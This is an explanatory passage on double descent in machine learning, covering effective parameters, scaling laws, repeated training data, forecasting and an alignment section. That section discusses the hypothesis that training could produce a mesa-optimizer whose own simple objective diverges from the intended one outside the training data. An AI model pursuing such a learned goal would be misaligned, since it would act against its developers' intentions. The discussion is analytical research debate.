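For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, the effective number of parameters is n/k, so averaging fewer neighbours gives a higher number. As an example, the table gives the effective number of parameters at x = 5 for each of the three small models fitted earlier to two points, one of which was mislabelled.

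| Parameters | Effective parameters at x = 5 | Size of error at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6,242 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.97 |

The effective parameter counts are large because x = 5 lies far from the data. As p increases, the error rises and then falls. But as the effective parameter count increases from 16 to 23 to 6,242, the error falls from 1.97 to 0.25 and then rises to 4.00, forming a U. Curth and colleagues found that the tree, boosting and random-feature curves all become U-shaped when plotted against effective parameters.

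For the forests I think little can be said against the objection, since nobody would call adding leaves and adding trees the same operation.

It is weaker for linear regression, because someone who adds features one at a time and always takes the minimum-norm fit will see the peak without deliberately switching anything.

The U-shaped curve also returns partly because of how the effective number of parameters is defined. If each label carries independent noise of variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of its squared weights, so the effective number of parameters is this variance on a different scale. Allerbo and Schön similarly criticize the measure as implicitly defined more or less through the generalization error. However, one can calculate it without any test labels.

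Curth and colleagues did not settle whether their explanation applies to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues had varied only width under a fixed training procedure, so their experiments have no obvious switch between ways of adding parameters. In a follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximated training as a long series of small linear steps, which makes a network's predictions a weighted sum of labels too. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As width grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. The method needs squared error and small training steps, and it probably takes too much computation to use on very large networks. It also doesn't explain why training arrives at fits that use fewer effective parameters on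 new inputs.

### Soft inductive biases

Wilson also thinks that parameter counts are misleading, but he emphasizes soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others without ruling any out. The penalty in his polynomial example is one such bias. In his view, larger networks can express more functions and are also more strongly biased towards simple ones.

Wilson measures simplicity by effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + c) over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, where c is a small constant. Directions in which a small change to the weights would spoil the fit have a large λ and add nearly 1 each to the sum, while directions in which the weights can move freely add almost nothing. He plots effective dimensionality for ResNet-18s of varying width on CIFAR-100 and for a linear model. In both, it rises up to the threshold and then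 falls along with the test error, which descends twice. The results from forests and from the physics of 1990 also support his view that double descent is not unique to deep learning.

He also cites bounds that limit test error to the training error plus a term that grows with the number of bits needed to store the trained model. Past the threshold, training error hardly changes, but larger networks can compress to fewer bits, so the bound tightens. This makes good performance after an exact fit less surprising, though a tighter bound does not guarantee that the test error itself falls.

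Researchers dispute whether effective dimensionality explains even the linear case. Curth and colleagues object that a measure of this type does not fall in linear regression once p exceeds n. If c is negligible, each of the n nonzero eigenvalues counts as 1, so the measure stays at n. It does fall in Wilson's linear example, so whether it falls seems to depend on c and on the features.

For deep networks, the larger gap is why greater size should strengthen the preference for simple solutions, which Wilson calls an open question. His best guess is that flat solutions fill most of the space of good fits as networks grow, so almost any search finds one. In a flat solution, the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized competitively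 with networks trained in the usual way. Belkin and colleagues had instead attributed the preference in neural networks to the training procedure.

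## Large-scale training, and the use of double descent in forecasting and alignment

Most of the controlled experiments trained a network on a small dataset for many passes, until it fitted the examples almost exactly. Developers train large language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and use most of the training text only about once. Whether double descent has anything to do with these models' success depends mainly on this difference.

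### Scaling curves without a peak

Before paying for a large model, developers train a series of small ones and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their test loss. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a model named Chinchilla. With n counting tokens of text, it is

L = E + A/p^a + B/n^b,

where E is the loss that no model can remove and A, B, a and b are positive constants. The loss in this formula falls whenever p or n grows, so a large peak would show up as a bad fit. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, refitted the formula to the original Chinchilla runs, leaving out the most expensive tenth. It predicted the loss of those runs with a typical error of about 2%.

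Hoffmann and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. This ratio, α ≈ 20, is well above the threshold of α = 1 in the simplest linear models. In the simplest solved model, label noise at α = 20 adds only σ²/19 to the error, and enlarging the model increases that term slightly. Some developers go much further from the threshold, and one set of runs that Bryant and Liu refitted reaches about 640 tokens per parameter.

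Parameter counts don't reliably locate the interpolation threshold in deep networks, but training loss gives a more direct reason to think that these models are not past it. The first time a network is trained on a passage, its training loss also estimates its test loss. This loss cannot reach zero because most sentences could continue in several ways. To interpolate, the network would have to train on the same text repeatedly until it memorized it. A language model trained on its text only once is still on the first descent, so double descent does not explain why a larger one does better.

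In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the advantage of larger models that doesn't depend on fitting the training data exactly. When a network learns a mixture of common and rare tasks, updates from the common tasks can overwrite what it has just learned about a rare one. A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks thoroughly. Their updates then weaken, so progress on the rare tasks can accumulate. In one experiment, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned a little each time it reappeared and then lost it, while larger ones retained more. They also added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

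The threshold is easier to reach when data is scarce and training passes over it many times. Bryant and Liu studied this situation in small networks for image classification, physical simulation and simple stories, and saw no double descent. They suggest two reasons. They recorded the best validation loss (loss on held-out examples) from each run, which works like early stopping and suppresses the peak. They also spaced their model sizes widely, so they may have missed a narrow peak between two sizes.

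Both reasons are plausible, and the first fits the linear theory, so their result is weak evidence that no peak would appear at the end of training. But neither reason explains why, in their experiment with 60,000 handwritten digits, even the best loss reached during training got worse beyond about 250,000 parameters. Their scaling law includes an overfitting term that grows with p and shrinks with the number of distinct examples, so for a fixed dataset it predicts that the loss keeps rising as the model grows, with no second descent.

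### Repeated data in language models

Language models are trained on some text more than once, because developers fail to remove all the duplicates from web collections and sometimes repeat high-quality sources on purpose. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured how this repetition affects a model. They trained each of their main models on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90% of these were unique, and the other 10% came from repeating a much smaller subset. For example, a subset of 100 million tokens appeared 100 times.

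That amount of repetition made a model with 800 million parameters perform nearly as badly as one with 340 million. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset very many times, did little damage. The damage was worst roughly when the model's training loss on the repeated subset approached zero. The model was therefore near an interpolation threshold for that subset, although it was nowhere near fitting the rest of its training text.

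The model size most affected also depended on the size of the repeated subset. With 122 repeats, the subset held about 82 million tokens, and the damage was greatest for models with about a billion parameters. With 1,220 repeats, it held about 8 million tokens, and the worst-affected models had between 10 and 100 million parameters. These performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a billion-parameter model performed like one 0.8 times its size. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from effective model complexity if n counted only the repeated text.

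Hernandez and colleagues explain the size of the effect with rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% and gets worse on everything else, as if it had lost half its parameters, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training can therefore move toward memorization even though the model predicts new text worse. Memorizing a tiny subset takes little capacity, and the model cannot memorize a large subset that appears only a few times.

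The test loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run only when repeated text made up 90% of the training tokens and the number of repeats was in the harmful range. At 50%, the loss had a long plateau instead of a rise. The researchers regard both as the same phenomenon, which seems reasonable because both coincide with memorization of the repeated text.

Average test loss also understated the harm to models' ability to copy text. With 3% repeated data at the worst repetition rate, some models copied a repeated paragraph no better than a normal model a third of their size, although their test loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. The repeated data also damaged induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

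Extrapolating from these results, Hernandez and colleagues predicted that training on the same data just twice could harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They heavily qualified this prediction because it assumes only 100 billion training tokens, and because training longer past the peak reduces the damage. They also said that modern language models generally fall outside the range of model and data sizes where earlier work had found double descent.

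### How much it matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent an "edge case", a surprising effect that does not appear prominently in practical applications. They expect no peak when training is suitably regularized, and note that published scaling studies of language models and vision Transformers generally show none. Explaining double descent for its own sake would then be little more than solving a puzzle.

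They still think the research has been worthwhile, because an extreme case can test general theories. Work on double descent led to rules for setting a separate learning rate for each layer of a network. It also made researchers reconsider memorization, the bias-variance tradeoff and the ability of many different models to fit the same data.

Their argument is convincing for the peak over model size, but less so for repeated data. Stopping early would be an unattractive remedy in the runs of Hernandez and colleagues, because the model would also miss the unique text still to come. Bryant and Liu note that developers of the largest language models are starting to reuse text as the supply from the web runs out. If developers repeat a subset of it often enough for a model to memorize, the effect could become a practical problem, but they can detect it by tracking the training loss on that subset.

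### Forecasting from smaller models

Double descent shows that a trend measured on small models can reverse, and that performance that worsens with scale can later improve. Someone who tested only models below the interpolation threshold could see error rising and wrongly conclude that every larger model would be worse. But to use double descent in a forecast, one needs to know when a reversal will come.

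An ordinary scaling law cannot represent a reversal at all. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula,

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ),

where y is the error, x is the quantity being scaled and the product has one factor for each "break". If a is zero, the curve is a series of nearly straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes. Break i occurs at x = dᵢ, where cᵢ gives the change in slope and fᵢ the smoothness of the bend. Double descent needs two breaks, one where the error starts to rise and one where it starts to fall again.

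Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to parts of two curves that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured on translation Transformers, and it accurately predicted the remaining points. In the plot against model size, though, the points used for fitting already covered both breaks and the peak, so the formula predicted only the continued descent after the peak.

They tested the limits of prediction on a different task, in which a small Transformer learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if averaged over infinitely many runs, and still needed data up to 415. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the measured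 points.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fell throughout, and others fell, rose and fell again. On 16 real double descent curves, the network's typical prediction error was about 3%, compared with 5% for the broken scaling law and 12% for a simple power law.

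Much of this advantage comes from an assumption about what happens after the error rises. If the last measured points are rising, the broken scaling law predicts that the error will rise forever. The network of Lee and colleagues predicts an eventual fall, because every artificial curve that rose in its training set later fell. Lee and colleagues justify this by saying that real curves are known to turn down eventually. But the 16 test curves were in the dataset because they showed double descent, so we can't use them to estimate how often a rise reverses in general.

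Neither method can predict the first reversal. Lee and colleagues never trained their network to predict a rise from a falling curve because they consider this inherently too difficult. In one of their examples, the network missed the rise for that reason. Including rises in the artificial curves improved predictions on the double descent data but slightly worsened them on a group of mostly smooth language-model curves.

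A forecaster who sees performance getting worse should therefore look for signs of an interpolation threshold. Double descent is a reasonable explanation if training error approaches zero at the model size where performance worsens, and if early stopping or weight decay removes the rise. There is no reason to expect double descent to bring recovery if training error is still high, or if the worsening measure is not test error but something else, such as how often a model repeats popular misconceptions. Even past the threshold, recovery can be temporary, since in the simplest solved model the error reaches a second minimum and then rises again.

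Double descent is also weak evidence that AI capabilities will jump suddenly and unpredictably. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the peak as occurring "predictably" where a model can barely fit its training set. Developers can watch training error approach zero and use smaller experiments to measure how the threshold moves with the amount of data. The peak is also a change in average error, which need not mean that a new ability has suddenly appeared. The addition experiment, which did not involve double descent, is better evidence for unpredictable jumps, because the improvement was abrupt and the earlier results did not show when it would come.

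### From exact fits to learned goals

Research on AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Evan Hubinger (2019) argued that double descent matters for alignment because it shows how much depends on inductive bias. A model can fit the training data exactly in very few ways at the interpolation threshold, but in many ways beyond it. Since test error improves once inductive bias can affect which of these fits training finds, Hubinger concluded that this bias contributes a great deal to the success of modern machine learning.

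Hubinger takes the inductive bias to be partly a preference for simplicity, which worries him. A procedure that searches for good actions can be a compact way to perform well on many tasks, so training might produce a model that carries out such a search with an objective of its own, which alignment researchers call mesa-optimization. A simple objective could match the intended one on the training data and differ from it elsewhere. In a follow-up, Hubinger added that, past the interpolation threshold, larger models may be simpler than smaller ones in the relevant sense, so the concern would not fade as models grow.

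Rohin Shah replied in the Alignment Newsletter in December 2019. He had dismissed the earlier results of Belkin and colleagues, but Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments persuaded him that double descent was real. However, he expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized" because there is so much data to train them on, and he noted that even the largest version of GPT-2, then a leading language model, underfitted its training text. Scaling results since then support his view, at least for the main phase of training, in which models see each text about once.

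Shah also questioned the explanation itself, because whatever favours simple fits acts throughout training and so ought to help at the threshold too. He suggested, much as the linear theory does, that the weights can move toward a simpler fit without raising the training error only when p exceeds n. But he could not see how this would explain double descent over training time.

Others replied that early stopping removes the peak, and one commenter doubted that there is a sharp change between regimes. On this view, greater capacity and better inductive bias both improve performance smoothly across all sizes. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak, but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases.

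His central point about goals does not depend on double descent. Training data cannot determine how a model behaves in situations unlike any in the data, whether or not the model fits every example exactly. In the two-point example from earlier, the straight line and the three-parameter minimum-norm solution both fit the two labels exactly, and their predictions are close between the training inputs. At x = 5, however, the line predicts 9 and the minimum-norm solution predicts about 3, while the correct answer is 5.

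Double descent provides little evidence about which goal a model would learn. In the second descent, larger models still fit the training data exactly, but their fits have lower error on new examples from the same source. Two models with equally low test error could still act differently in situations that this source rarely or never produces, and the concern about misaligned goals is mostly about such situations.

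The step from small weights to simple goals is also uncertain. The evidence from the solved models and from random features is about the norm of the weights, which depends on how we scale the inputs. Suppose we rescale the wave in the three-parameter example so that its value at x = 1.1 is 0.1 instead of 1. The model can still express the same functions, but the minimum-norm solution now has an intercept of 0, a slope of 1 and a wave weight of 1. Its prediction at x = 5 changes from about 3 to exactly 5.

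One reply to Hubinger pointed out that people use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, but a function can be one without the other. A smooth curve through many random points needs a long description, and a square wave can be described briefly despite its abrupt jumps. Small weights tend to make a function smooth, but the argument about search procedures concerns short descriptions. Another objection was that a basic feedforward network uses each weight only once per input. It would need separate weights for every repetition of a loop that takes a few lines of code, so a search procedure might not be simple for such a network to represent.

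### What a network stores

Interpretability research, which examines the internal workings of networks, is a more direct way to find out what kind of solution training has selected. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied very small networks at the AI company Anthropic. Earlier work there had shown that such networks can represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have neurons, because features can share neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, works well for features that rarely occur together, since they seldom interfere.

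The new study limited the amount of training data. With small datasets, the networks used superposition to store individual training examples, which suit it especially well because no two ever appear at once. With larger datasets, the networks stored general features. The Anthropic team observed double descent as the networks shifted from storing examples to storing features, and described the investigation as very preliminary. *More findings on memorization and double descent* replicated some of the results.

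In these toy networks, the rise in test error accompanies an identifiable change in what the network represents. But according to a discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, an extension of the study to repeated data found both stored examples and general features in the same network. Similarly, Hernandez and colleagues' language models memorized one part of their text while still learning from the rest.
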